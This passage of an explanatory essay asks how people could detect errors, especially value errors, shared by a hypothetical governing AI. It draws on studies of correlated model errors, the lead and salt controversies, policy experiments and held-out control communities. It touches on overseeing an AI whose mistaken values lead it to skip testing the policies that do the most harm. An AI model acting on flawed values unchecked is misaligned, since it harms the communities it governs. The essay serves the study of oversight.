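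Tieman and Markou took a related precaution in their study of 38 models, which included some from 2026. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, then measured how much more often the pair gave the same wrong answer than this would predict. The average was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was about 0.09 among the pairs whose writing differed most in structure, so some combinations of models are more independent than others. But the method treats an error that all 38 models make as a tempting answer, so it leaves out the most widely shared errors.

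Correlated errors also limit what people can gain by combining systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, yet the majority answer was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models failed on a question, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculated that the votes of 17 models that interpret images as well as text were worth about as much as those of three independent models.

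*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but Spiro cites typical figures of only 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Spiro suggests that these separately developed models err alike because they learned from much of the same public internet, went through similar training on human feedback, and have similar designs, but the study could not separate these possible causes.

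Spiro also found that the models were too confident or too doubtful about much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT appeared. This result rests on only five topics and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is right, the models inherited some of their errors from people, and people who check an AI's decisions may not notice mistakes they also make.

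### Errors without an answer key

All these researchers could count errors because they had something to check the models against, such as a survey, an answer key or the outcome of an event. A value error may have no such reference. Suppose a governing AI predicted exactly how residents would answer every survey question about the care of old people. By Zerhoudi's standard it would make no errors, yet both the AI and the residents could give too little weight to old people's lives.

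The measured errors are also mostly mistakes of fact, which a governing AI would have reason to correct once it discovered them. It would not have the same reason to correct an error in its values. So even if 58 percent of a governing AI's factual errors were shared across today's models, we could infer little about its values from that figure. The causes of sharing are more likely to apply to values, because copies with the same weights and instructions would have the same values as well as the same beliefs.

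Zerhoudi's correction would be harder to apply to errors in an AI's values. It worked for five countries because people in seven others had already said what they thought. For value errors, we would need to know what the AI should have valued in at least a few communities, and asking the residents would tell us this only if they did not share the mistake.

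## What happened when a harm was present almost everywhere?

Almost everyone in an industrial society takes in lead and salt. Researchers could learn little about the part of the exposure that everyone shared by comparing people within those societies, and they made progress when they found people who had escaped most of it. The most useful of these people for studying lead had died long ago, and the dispute over lead ended in broad agreement. Researchers studying salt used four living populations whose way of life differed from everyone else's in many ways, and they argued for years about what the comparison proved.

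### Lead in the control group

In the 1920s, American companies began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. Needleman (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that at least 13 of the workers who made the additive died and more than 300 became psychotic. General Motors asked Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati, to advise on its plant in Dayton, Ohio.

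Kehoe measured lead in workers who handled the additive and, as a control group, in workers at the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it is a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing contaminated air. Kehoe then went to a village outside Mexico City, where he tested the residents' blood, urine and feces, and their soil, food, water and tableware. He found lead in the villagers and took this as proof that he had been right. He had also found lead in the pottery they used to cook and serve food, but he dismissed this finding.

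The village was a reasonable control for exposure to the fuel additive, but Kehoe was making a claim about whether lead belongs in the body at all. To test that, he needed people with no lead from any source. The question would have stayed open if he had had no control group. Instead, Kehoe could say that he had answered his critics, because the results from a factory in Ohio and a village in Mexico seemed to confirm each other, even though both groups were contaminated.

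Kehoe's measurements even made scientists' beliefs about the natural amount of lead in people less accurate. In a dissenting chapter of a 1980 National Academy of Sciences report, Clair Patterson, the geochemist who became Kehoe's main opponent, wrote that until 1923 scientists had thought Americans carried almost no lead. That was wrong for Americans but nearly right for people who had never been near a smelter. After Kehoe published, scientists knew roughly how much lead Americans carried and mistook it for the natural amount.

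The companies that made and sold the additive helped to pay for the laboratory Kehoe directed, and he was also medical director of one of them, the Ethyl Corporation. Needleman says that for about fifty years nearly all funding for research on lead came from industry, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman knew and admired Patterson, so he is not a neutral witness. The funding does not prove that Kehoe was wrong, and contaminated controls could have misled a researcher with no such ties. But because the funding was so concentrated, hardly anyone else was collecting data that could have contradicted him. A governing AI that kept the records for every town would have a similar monopoly on data, whatever its intentions.

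### A cleaner laboratory

Patterson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across lead pollution while trying to date the Earth by measuring how much uranium had decayed into lead. He kept finding more lead in his chemicals and samples than theory predicted. To get rid of the excess, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where the staff wore gowns and masks.

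Kehoe's laboratory and others had lead in their chemicals, instruments and air, which raised every reading. Suppose a modern bone contains 100 units of lead and an ancient one contains 1, and a dirty laboratory adds 10 units to each. The readings are 110 and 11, so an analyst who trusts them will conclude that ancient people had a tenth as much lead as we do, when the true figure is a hundredth. The difference between the readings is still correct, at 99 units, but the analyst cannot tell from them that the ancient bone is almost free of lead.

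Patterson also objected to the word "normal", which people used both for levels near the average and for levels that do no harm. He proposed calling a level "typical" if it is common today and "natural" if it existed before people contaminated the environment. Kehoe had used measurements of typical levels to draw a conclusion about natural levels.

Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* describes several pieces of evidence that the two differed. Seawater off southern California contained a lot of lead at the surface and much less further down, as one would expect if the lead had recently arrived from above. Snow from 7,000 feet up Mount Lassen, in northern California, contained lead with the same mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) as the lead in Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline. Lead from prehistoric sediments off the California coast had a different mix. Patterson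 and his colleagues also sampled the Greenland ice sheet, whose layers can be dated, and found that lead in the snow had risen substantially over recent decades.

In 1966 Patterson joined an expedition to Antarctica and found lead pollution there as well. By then, no village on Earth could have served as a control group free of industrial lead. Ice layers and the remains of ancient people made a comparison possible because they came from an earlier time.

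### Was it really a hundred times the natural level?

Needleman writes that Patterson showed that modern people had 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people before technology. He lists as evidence mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and Greenland ice. But Patterson had not yet measured lead in ancient people when he first published the figure in 1965. *Lead*, Caltech's October 1965 summary of his work, explains that he inferred the natural level from the amounts of other metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. It adds that ancient teeth and bones might later allow direct measurements.

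The summary gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbs in a day, in micrograms:

| Source | Natural environment | City in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | about 1 | 31 |

A city dweller who did not smoke absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead each day. Patterson's figure of 100 times is for the lead that had built up in the body.

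Later measurements roughly support him. According to *Historical overview and new directions in bioarchaeological trace element analysis*, the ratio of lead to calcium in the remains of ancient Peruvians was one hundredth of that in modern people in England and the United States. However, the same review gives lead concentrations from 0.04 to 3.4 micrograms per gram for the bones and teeth of early populations, so the size of the difference depends heavily on which ancient population is used.

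Estimates for blood vary even more. Patterson put the average American level in 1965 at about 25 micrograms per deciliter, which implies a natural level of about 0.25 if the factor is 100. *A protocol for a systematic review of the effectiveness of interventions* cites an estimate of 0.016 for preindustrial people, at least 50 times lower than any level reported in today's most remote populations. *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure* cites an estimate of 2 from the Global Burden of Disease project, but argues that the true level may have been lower. The figure of 2 looks too high, because American adults averaged only 1.64 in 1999–2002, when they were still taking in some industrial lead.

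Comparing living people would have missed most of the excess lead. Patterson told a Senate hearing in 1966 that blood lead was about 17 micrograms per deciliter in American cities and 11 outside them. That difference of 6 is only 35 to 40 percent of the city dwellers' excess, whether the natural level was 0.016, 0.25 or 2. The rest was also present in the countryside, so it canceled out of the comparison, just as the shared part of the error did in the ten towns.

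At the same hearing, Kehoe said that people had never been able to escape absorbing lead. In a sense he was right, but he was defending levels that turned out to be avoidable. Regulators phased out leaded gasoline, and the average level in American adults fell 87 percent, from 13.1 in 1976–1980 to 1.64 about two decades later. Removing lead from paint, water pipes and food cans also contributed to the drop. Nobody had to know the natural level to see from this drop that most of the "normal" amount of lead was unnecessary.

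None of these comparisons showed that typical levels were harmful. Kehoe thought that people had adapted to them and that a person either had lead poisoning or did not. Patterson answered that a few thousand years was too little time to adapt, and that the harm from a poison increases gradually with the dose. Both were arguing about what to expect, and other researchers had to look for the damage itself. Needleman reports that they found effects on children's psychological performance at lower and lower levels of lead. By 2022, *Blood Lead Monitoring in a Former Mining Area in Euskirchen, Germany* described harm to children's cognitive development at blood levels below 5 micrograms per deciliter and said that scientists considered no level safe.

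People looking for a governing AI's value errors would have to take both of these steps, and each would be harder. A value error leaves no chemical trace like the recognizable mix of isotopes in lead from gasoline. People could learn from records how a town lived before the AI arrived, but that way of life might have been worse. Less lead is better because our bodies do not need it, but there is no similar reason to think that the values people held before the AI were right.

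### Salt in 52 populations

Salt is harder to judge than lead because the body needs some sodium, the component of salt that researchers suspect of raising blood pressure. Several studies had compared heavy and light salt eaters within a single population, such as men in Chicago. Taubes says in *Crystallizing a debate* that these studies never found any sign that the heavy salt eaters had higher blood pressure. One would expect this result if salt were harmless, but also if almost everyone ate enough salt to raise their blood pressure and the studies measured each person's intake badly.

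INTERSALT, an international study, was a way to look beyond a single population. One of its two principal investigators was Geoffrey Rose, who had imagined the population in which everyone smokes. *Intersalt* (1988) presents its results for 10,079 men and women aged 20 to 59 at 52 centers around the world. Investigators followed the same protocol everywhere and estimated how much salt people ate from the sodium in their urine over 24 hours. The centers ranged from almost no sodium, among the Yanomami of the Brazilian Amazon, to 242 millimoles a day in northern China. (A difference of 100 millimoles corresponds to about 6 grams of salt.)

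Four remote populations ate little salt: the Yanomami, the Xingu of Brazil, and rural groups in Kenya and Papua New Guinea. Their intake ranged from under 1 gram to 3 grams a day, compared with more than 9 grams elsewhere. Carvalho and colleagues reported that their systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, averaged 103, compared with 120 at the other centers. High blood pressure affected 5 percent of the Kenyan group and almost nobody in the other three. In most of the world blood pressure rises with age, but in these four populations it rose little or not at all.

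Across the other 48 centers, blood pressure rose faster with age where people ate more salt, but neither median blood pressure nor the share of people with high blood pressure was significantly higher. The table gives estimates from a later analysis, *Intersalt revisited* (Elliott, Stamler and colleagues, 1996), of how populations with 100 millimoles more sodium a day differ from others.

| Difference in systolic pressure (mm Hg) | All 52 populations | Without the four |
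|---|---|---|
| Median pressure | 4.5 higher | 2.5 higher (standard error 2.6) |
| Rise between ages 25 and 55 | 10 to 11 greater | 9 to 12 greater |

Without the four remote populations, the estimate for median pressure is about as large as its standard error, so the data are consistent with anything from a small benefit of salt to a harm larger than the original estimate. The other 48 centers therefore provide little evidence either way about whether salt affects median pressure.

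Four populations out of 52 can matter this much because, as with the journeys to school, precision depends on how much the exposure varies, measured by the sum of the squared distances from the average. The 48 centers averaged 165 millimoles. Suppose that each of them was about 30 millimoles from that average, and that the four remote populations were all at 20. The sum is then about 121,000 with the four and 43,000 without them, so leaving out 8 percent of the populations would remove nearly two-thirds of the information about the line. Elliott and colleagues defended keeping the four partly for this reason, since they had designed the study to cover as wide a range of salt intake as possible.

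### Were the four populations comparable?

When one population influences the result this much, its other peculiarities influence it too. In *The Yanomami indians in the INTERSALT study*, Mancilha-Carvalho and Souza e Silva list many things besides salt that could explain why the Yanomami have low blood pressure. They are lean and physically active, drink no alcohol, and eat little saturated fat and plenty of fiber and potassium. They also live in isolated communities without money or jobs. INTERSALT measured weight, alcohol and potassium, so its analysts could adjust for those, but it did not measure most of the rest.

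Carvalho and colleagues offered a partial answer. Some of the other centers also had low average weight or few drinkers, but people there ate 7 to 12 grams of salt a day, and between 8 and 19 percent of them had high blood pressure. So being lean, or not drinking, was not enough to prevent it. This counts against each of the simplest rival explanations on its own, but it does not exclude a combination of them or some unmeasured effect of an isolated life.

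Studies of migrants help address a different concern, that the four populations inherited a tendency to low blood pressure. Elliott and colleagues cite research in which people moved from a traditional rural life to a city and their blood pressure rose within weeks. Ancestry cannot explain the rise, because the migrants' ancestry did not change. But many things besides salt intake changed when they moved.

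The unexposed populations also did not stay unexposed. According to *Salt and Brazilian ancestry*, a 2001 editorial, the Yanomami disliked salted food in the 1980s but had since begun adding much more salt to their cooking, so repeating the comparison now would give weaker evidence. Communities that remained outside a governing AI's influence by accident would probably also be few, remote and unusual, and they might not stay outside it for long.

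### The 1996 reanalysis

Across the 48 centers, blood pressure rose faster with age where people ate more salt, but was no higher overall. This implies that young adults in those places started with lower pressure. The Salt Institute, a salt producers' trade organization, pointed this out and asked for the raw data. The investigators refused, citing the independence of their research and the confidentiality of the participants, but ran several analyses the institute had requested. The link between salt and the rise with age held in all of them. Taubes reports in *The (Political) Science of Salt* that one of INTERSALT's own collaborators and the statistician David Freedman found flaws in the institute's analysis, yet agreed that the pattern seemed inexplicable. Freedman and Petitti (2001) later called the data "somewhat contradictory" in *Salt and Blood Pressure*.

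Elliott and colleagues also revised their estimates for individuals. INTERSALT had collected one day's urine from most people, and a person's sodium varies so much from day to day that one sample is a poor guide to their habits. Noise of this kind makes a real association look weaker than it is, an effect known as regression dilution. In the simplest case,

measured slope = true slope × b/(b + w)

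where b is the variance between people's usual intakes and w is the variance from day to day within one person. Elliott and colleagues say that w can be as much as three times b, in which case the measured slope is only a quarter of the true one. After correcting for this, they estimated that people with 100 millimoles more sodium a day had systolic pressure 3 to 6 mm Hg higher. Elliott (1991), in *The INTERSALT Study*, had earlier given 2.2 after adjusting for other factors. The new range agreed with the estimate from comparing populations, and the investigators took this as support for both.

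The correction enlarges a false association just as much as a true one. The epidemiologists George Davey Smith and Andrew Phillips also objected that the method assumed a person's sodium and blood pressure do not rise and fall together over a few weeks. If they do, the corrected figure is too high. The investigators replied that the evidence as a whole supported a causal link. But one of them, Michael Marmot, told Taubes that in retrospect he did not find the reanalysis compelling.

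Even a flawless correction for regression dilution would not have settled the question about the four remote populations. Regression dilution mainly affects comparisons between individuals, because averaging about 200 people at each center already removes most of the day-to-day noise. The Yanomami also differ from people in Chicago in ways other than salt intake, and neither averaging nor the correction removes those differences.

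In trials, researchers have lowered people's salt intake while changing little else in their lives. Elliott's overview of such trials found that cutting sodium by 70 to 75 millimoles a day lowered systolic pressure by 2.9 mm Hg on average. That is about 4 mm Hg per 100 millimoles, close to the estimate from all 52 populations. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Blood Pressure in relation to 24-Hour Urinary Sodium and Potassium Excretion*, found a reduction of 5.5 mm Hg in people with high blood pressure but only 1.3 mm Hg in people with normal pressure. So salt raises blood pressure, though the short-term effect is small for most people. The trials cannot show what a lifetime with almost no salt would do, and the four populations remain some of the best evidence on that question.

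## Can deliberate policy variation expose a shared error?

The salt trials showed an effect by cutting ordinary people's salt intake, so they did not need volunteers who lived like the Yanomami. People under a governing AI could test its policies in a similar way through deliberate policy variation, which means giving communities different policies in order to learn from the differences. This can reveal a shared error even if no community has ever had the right policy.

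### A contrast between two wrong policies

Suppose a governing AI gives too much weight to exam results and too little to children's free time, so it sets a nine-hour school day in every town. The best school day would be six hours, but no town has one. Let x₀ be the length the AI has chosen and x* the best length, and suppose that a town with a school day of x hours loses

c(x − x*)²

points on its life rating, where c determines how fast the harm grows. If c is 1, every town loses 3² = 9 points, and there is no contrast.

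Now suppose that half the towns, drawn by lot, lengthen the day by δ and the other half shorten it by δ. The difference in loss between the two groups is

c(x₀ + δ − x*)² − c(x₀ − δ − x*)² = 4cδ(x₀ − x*)

If δ is half an hour, the towns with 9.5 hours lose 12.25 points and the towns with 8.5 hours lose 6.25, a contrast of 6 points in favor of the shorter day. Both groups still keep children in school far too long, but people now know which way to move. If the AI had chosen six hours, each group would lose 0.25 points and there would be no contrast.

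The 6-point contrast shows the direction of the error but not its size. The contrast would be the same if c were 2 and the best day were 7.5 hours, but the shared loss would then be only 4.5 points. In principle, a third group that kept the nine-hour day could help determine the size, because the average loss of the two outer groups exceeds the loss of the middle group by cδ², which is 0.25 points if c is 1 and 0.5 if c is 2. But measuring a 0.25-point gap with the same relative precision as the 6-point contrast would take more than 400 times as many towns in each group.

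It would be easier to keep cutting one hour at a time until a cut no longer helped. People could compare nine hours with eight, then eight with seven, then seven with six. They would find gains of 5, 3 and 1 points, which add up to the whole shared loss of 9. Comparing six hours with five would show a loss of 1 point, so they would stay at six. They would not need to know c or even the formula, but if each comparison took two years, all four would take eight years.

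### From factories to farming counties

This way of learning comes from industry. Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, argued that a factory should run its processes to produce both the product and information about how to improve it. According to a description in Pharmaceutical Technology, staff make changes small enough that the product stays acceptable, and compensate for the small changes by collecting a lot of data. They then move the process to a better setting and start again.

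Communities are harder to experiment on than chemical processes, partly because people affect one another. Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, adapt the method to a small number of large districts. They pair similar districts, then offer a program to slightly more people in one district of each pair and to slightly fewer in the other. To get the slope, they divide the difference between the two districts' changes in average outcome by the difference in policy. The districts' average outcomes can differ at the start, because each district is compared with its own past, but both districts must respond to the policy in the same way.

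The slope includes the effects that people within a district have on one another, so this design can recover the missing intercept as long as few effects cross district borders. In the earlier example of tax breaks, comparing towns showed a gain of 0.5 points per unit, although the overall effect was a loss of 0.3. Suppose those ten towns made up one region, and the AI raised the tax break throughout that region and lowered it throughout a similar one. Comparing the regions would show the loss of 0.3, but the ten towns would then count as a single observation.

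Viviano and Rudder tested the design with Precision Development, an organization that gives farming advice in developing countries. The experiment sent local weather forecasts to farmers in rural Pakistan and covered more than 250,000 farmers in 25 counties. Spillovers were likely because 80 percent of farmers in a survey said they shared weather information with others. The first wave varied the share of farmers who received forecasts around 50 percent, and the second around 70 percent. Reaching more farmers made people's beliefs about the next day's weather more accurate across the county in the first wave, but made almost no difference in the second. The researchers estimate that stopping at 70 percent instead of sending forecasts to everyone would save about a million dollars a year across Pakistan.

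Failing to find a slope is evidence that a policy is the best one only if the test was likely to detect a slope that existed, which depends on the number of pairs. With five pairs, all five differences would point the same way by chance 2 times in 32, or about 6 percent of the time, so even perfect agreement would miss the usual 5 percent threshold. With six pairs, the figure is about 3 percent.

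### When the slope misleads

Even a precise test can miss a shared error, because it covers only the policies the experimenters vary. If the AI varies the school day and finds no slope, it may have chosen the right school day but still have closed too many hospitals.

The variation also has to be wide enough to reveal the error. Suppose the AI pays for two doctors at each town's hospital, but a hospital needs eight to keep an emergency department open at night. If some towns try one doctor and others try three, none of them can keep the department open at night. The towns with three may do slightly worse, because the money for the third doctor came from something useful. Comparing the towns would then suggest that fewer doctors are better, although a town with eight would do much better than any of them. Small changes reliably show which direction to move in only if outcomes improve steadily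 as policy approaches the best option.

Wide variation carries a different risk. If δ were three hours instead of half an hour, half the towns would have the ideal six-hour school day, but the other half would have a twelve-hour day and lose 36 points. People would learn the answer at once, but the experiment would badly harm the children in the second group. Whether anyone may assign policies this way is a separate question.

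### Drawing lots for several policies at once

The argument about slopes assumes that the two groups of towns are otherwise alike. Suppose prosperous towns score 10 points higher than poor ones whatever their school day. If the AI gave the shorter day only to prosperous towns, they would score 16 points higher than the others instead of 6. If it gave the shorter day only to poor towns, they would score 4 points lower, and the shorter day would look harmful. An analyst could adjust for prosperity, but not for differences that nobody has measured. Assigning the shorter day by lot makes large differences between the groups unlikely, measured or not, if there are enough towns.

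Experimenters can draw lots for several policies at the same time, which is called a factorial design. Penn State's *A Quick History of the Design of Experiments (DOE)* traces it to the agricultural research of R. A. Fisher and his co-workers between 1918 and the 1940s. With 80 towns and three possible changes (a shorter school day, home visits to old people, and libraries open in the evening), separate lots for each change produce eight combinations, with ten towns in each. To judge the school day, an analyst compares the 40 towns that shortened it with the 40 that did not. Half the towns in each group also have home visits, so the effect of the visits cancels out. The same 80 towns are used to judge the other two changes. Testing each change separately against a shared control group would require four groups of 20, so each comparison would involve half as many towns.

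A factorial design can also reveal whether one policy's effect depends on another. For example, a shorter school day might help only in towns where the library is open, because children elsewhere have nowhere to go. However, measuring how much the benefit differs between the two kinds of town takes about four times as many towns as measuring the average benefit with the same precision.

Factorial designs make it easy to add policies, which reduces the risk of leaving out the one that matters. But a comparison of 100 towns cannot separate the effects of more than 99 policies without further assumptions, and a governing AI would make thousands of decisions. Testing many policies also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 policies that make no difference, using the 5 percent threshold, on average one will appear to matter.

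People could partly avoid this problem by varying a value instead of a policy. In half the towns, the AI could give slightly more weight to children's free time, which would change its decisions about school hours, homework, parks and much else. If this improved 200 decisions and each added 0.03 points to a town's rating, no realistic experiment could detect any single improvement, but together they would add 6 points. This assumes that people could adjust one value without disturbing the others, which may not be possible in a complicated system.

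### Why the number of communities matters most

When a policy applies to a whole town, the sample size is the number of towns, not the number of people. Suppose the towns' true average ratings vary with a standard deviation of σ = 5 points for reasons unrelated to the policy, and ratings within each town have a standard deviation of 20. If researchers survey 100 people in each town, the standard deviation of the measured averages will be about 5.4 points. Surveying 10,000 people in each town will only lower it to about 5.0, because a larger survey doesn't reduce the true differences between towns.

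With k towns in each of two groups, chance alone typically makes the groups' averages differ by σ√(2/k). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the difference has to be about 2.8 times as large:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8σ√(2/k)

The table shows the result for σ = 5.

| Towns in each group | Detectable difference in rating |
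|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 1.4 |

Detecting the 6-point contrast from the school day would therefore take about 11 towns in each group. If the AI changed the day by a quarter of an hour instead of half an hour, the contrast would be 3 points and the experiment would need 44 towns in each group. In general, halving the change quadruples the number of towns needed. A factory can make small changes and wait for more batches, but a country has a limited number of towns.

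Researchers can detect smaller differences by measuring every town before the experiment and comparing the changes. If towns' ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a spread of only 3.2 points, and researchers with ten towns in each group can detect a difference of 4.0 points instead of 6.3. Pairing similar towns helps for the same reason.

### Twenty thousand smokers in 22 communities

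The Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT), run by the US National Cancer Institute, used both methods. According to Lynn and Thompson (2020), in *Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation*, the researchers recruited 11 pairs of communities, ten in the United States and one in Canada, with populations from about 49,000 to 251,000. The communities in each pair, such as Raleigh and Greensboro in North Carolina, were near each other and similar in size, age, income and education. After surveying smoking and recent quitting in all 22 communities, the researchers randomly chose one in each pair to receive a four-year campaign against smoking through doctors, employers, schools, religious organizations and the local media.

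The campaign mainly targeted heavy smokers, who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. The researchers designed the trial to detect a quit rate 10 percentage points higher in the campaign communities, such as 25 percent rather than 15. Lynn and Thompson explain that the trial's statistical power depended mainly on the number of communities and how much quit rates varied between them, and less on the number of smokers in each.

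Glynn, Shopland and colleagues (1995), in *Community intervention trial for smoking cessation (COMMIT)*, report the results for more than 20,000 smokers:

| Smokers | Quit with the campaign | Quit without it | Difference in points (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 18.0% | 18.7% | −0.7 (−3.1 to 1.9) |
| Light to moderate | 30.6% | 27.5% | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.7) |

The trial failed to show the planned 10-point benefit among heavy smokers, but the result is still informative. The communities were similar enough for 11 pairs to give a narrow interval, which makes a benefit above 2 points unlikely. Among lighter smokers, the trial detected a modest benefit that a comparison of two or three towns would probably have missed.

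The trial's second paper, also called *Community intervention trial for smoking cessation (COMMIT)*, reports that the share of adults who smoked heavily fell by 2.9 percentage points in both groups of communities. So something was reducing heavy smoking in both groups, perhaps changing attitudes across North America, but the researchers could not identify it from the trial because they had not varied it.

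### Who picks the places?

In COMMIT, the communities that received the campaign were chosen at random, but governments that run policy trials often choose the places themselves. Wang and Yang study such trials by the Chinese government in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), and their 2021 working paper of the same title gives the detailed figures. From 19,812 government documents, they identified 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, most of them trials of policies that might later apply nationwide.

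In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than the places they were compared with, although the central planning commission had advised choosing fairly representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to conflicting incentives within the government. Taking part in a successful trial was associated with a better chance of promotion, and local leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more trials. Ministries also assigned 28.8 percent more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became minister.

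Local officials also tried harder during a trial. They spent about 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, such as agriculture or infrastructure. Officials elsewhere made no such increase when the policy became national.

The central government only partly corrected for these biases. Wang and Yang looked at trial sites that received extra money from land sales for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a site's land revenue doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national, as though the policy had produced the good results that the money paid for. Overall, they estimate that policies' effects on local economic growth were 74 percent smaller beyond the trial sites.

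One reform, for example, gave counties more control over their own finances. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, and Wang and Yang project that the average effect across the country would have been about zero. The early trial sites were mostly rich, so their results made the reform look better than it was. But the government went on to try it in more than 1,100 counties, including many poor ones, and never made it national.

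Wang and Yang do not try to determine whether China would have done better without experiments. They cite studies that found little bias of this kind in the choice of sites for microcredit and cash-transfer trials, so such bias is avoidable.

A governing AI could easily avoid some of this bias, since it could choose trial towns by lot and would not be hoping for promotion. But the trial towns might still receive extra effort. The AI could give ten towns more attention than it could later give a thousand, and human officials in those ten might still want to impress it. Fixing each trial's budget in advance and having someone other than the AI analyze the results would help.

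### Who picks the policies?

Who decides what to vary matters even more. An AI that gives little weight to children's free time has little reason to test a shorter school day. It might run excellent experiments on textbooks and teaching methods, raise exam results every year, and never vary the policy that does the most harm. This can happen even if the AI is hiding nothing, because the error that leads it to choose a bad policy also leads it to judge the alternatives not worth testing.

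Much of the variation in Chinese policy came from outside the central government. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 percent of new ideas first appeared at the local level. Nearly a quarter of those local ideas eventually became national pilots or directives. After 2013, the central government tightened its control. Local governments became twice as likely to copy its directives word for word, and officials who innovated lost their earlier advantage in promotion.

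Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies handed down from the center were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local industry and investment. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms because the central government told them to. The researchers are concerned with the cost of these mismatches, but central direction also leaves less policy variation to learn from. A governing AI that wrote every town's policies could reduce that variation much further.

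Residents, or researchers with different moral views, could list the policies and values to vary and leave the AI to design the experiments. They would still miss any error they shared with the AI. If nobody had ever thought of shortening the school day, for example, it would not be on anyone's list. Experimenters also have to measure the harm, and a system that ignores loneliness may not measure it.

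### What if communities experiment on their own?

If people do not trust a governing AI to plan the variation, they could leave it to the communities, but each community may then prefer to wait for its neighbors to try things first. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) model this problem with two districts. Each district chooses a policy and decides whether to try to improve it, which lowers its payoff by k. The attempt succeeds with probability p and is then worth 1. After seeing the results, each district can keep its own policy or copy the other's.

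Suppose the districts want exactly the same thing, p is 0.5 and k is 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, since the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if its neighbor is already experimenting, a second attempt helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which happens with probability 0.25. The district's expected gain is then 0.25, less than the cost, so it waits. Yet the second attempt would have benefited both districts, for a total expected gain of 0.5, which exceeds the cost.

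Districts with somewhat different preferences would together gain the most by trying similar policies, because each could then use the other's successes. Callander and Harstad find that a district left to itself may instead choose a policy that its neighbor dislikes, and that it does not much like itself, so that the neighbor has to run its own experiment rather than copy. The two policies end up further apart than either district's preferences would justify.

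A central government can sometimes improve matters by promising to impose a single policy on everyone later. Each district then has a reason to develop a successful policy that the center might adopt, and to make it acceptable to others. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) gives the example of the Massachusetts health reform, whose elements later became part of national policy. But imposing one policy also forces some districts to give up a policy that suited them better.

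Wang and Yang contrast this with China, where officials competing for promotion may have run too many experiments rather than too few. A governing AI that cared about all its communities would have no reason to free-ride, since it would count the benefits to them all. Communities acting independently might run fewer experiments, but they could try things the AI would never consider.

Making their policies converge would not always help either. In Callander and Harstad's model, each district knows which kind of policy it prefers and is unsure only whether an attempt to improve it will succeed. If both districts preferred a nine-hour school day, they could keep trying to improve the nine-hour day without ever learning that six hours would be better. They would learn this only if at least one tried a school day that neither wanted.

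## Can a held-out control community supply the missing baseline?

A held-out control community is one that people keep outside the governing AI's influence, where the residents go on making their own decisions about schools, hospitals and everything else. Comparing it with the governed communities tests all of the AI's decisions at once, including those nobody would have thought to vary. For example, if the control community already has a six-hour school day for its own reasons, nobody has to think of testing one in advance.

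### A total without a breakdown

Suppose a governing AI gives too little weight to friendship in thousands of decisions about housing, work and transport. A control town differs from the governed towns in all those decisions, so its residents should have more friends and higher life ratings, even if nobody suspected a problem.

However, the comparison shows only the AI's net effect. Let G be what a town gains from the AI's good decisions and B, as before, the shared loss. Apart from noise and local errors, governed towns differ from the control by G − B. If B is 15 and G is 6, the governed towns score 9 points lower, and people know that something is badly wrong but not what. If G is 20, they score 5 points higher and the AI looks like a success, although its error still lowers every town's score by 15 points.

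A held-out control community shows life without the AI, but the baseline for an error is life with the AI's benefits and without that error. A control is therefore most useful for revealing an error that outweighs the benefits, and people could then look for the cause by deliberately varying policies. A control also doesn't help with errors that its residents share with the AI.

A control community must meet four conditions even to show life without the AI. The AI's policies and values must not reach it. It must be comparable to the governed communities, meaning that without the AI they would have fared about as well as it does. It must be isolated from them, because they could otherwise help or harm it. And people must maintain it long enough for slow harms to appear.

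### Facebook users who see no ads

Technology companies run control groups of this kind, which they call holdouts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied one that Facebook started in 2013. Facebook uses each new user's ID number to decide at random whether they will see ads in their newsfeed, the main list of posts. About 0.5 percent of users see none, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook.

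In 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 users from both groups in 13 countries. They offered each person a randomly chosen amount, from 5 to 100 dollars, to deactivate their account for a month, and later made a real offer to some of those who accepted. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with ads. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a true difference of more than $3.18.

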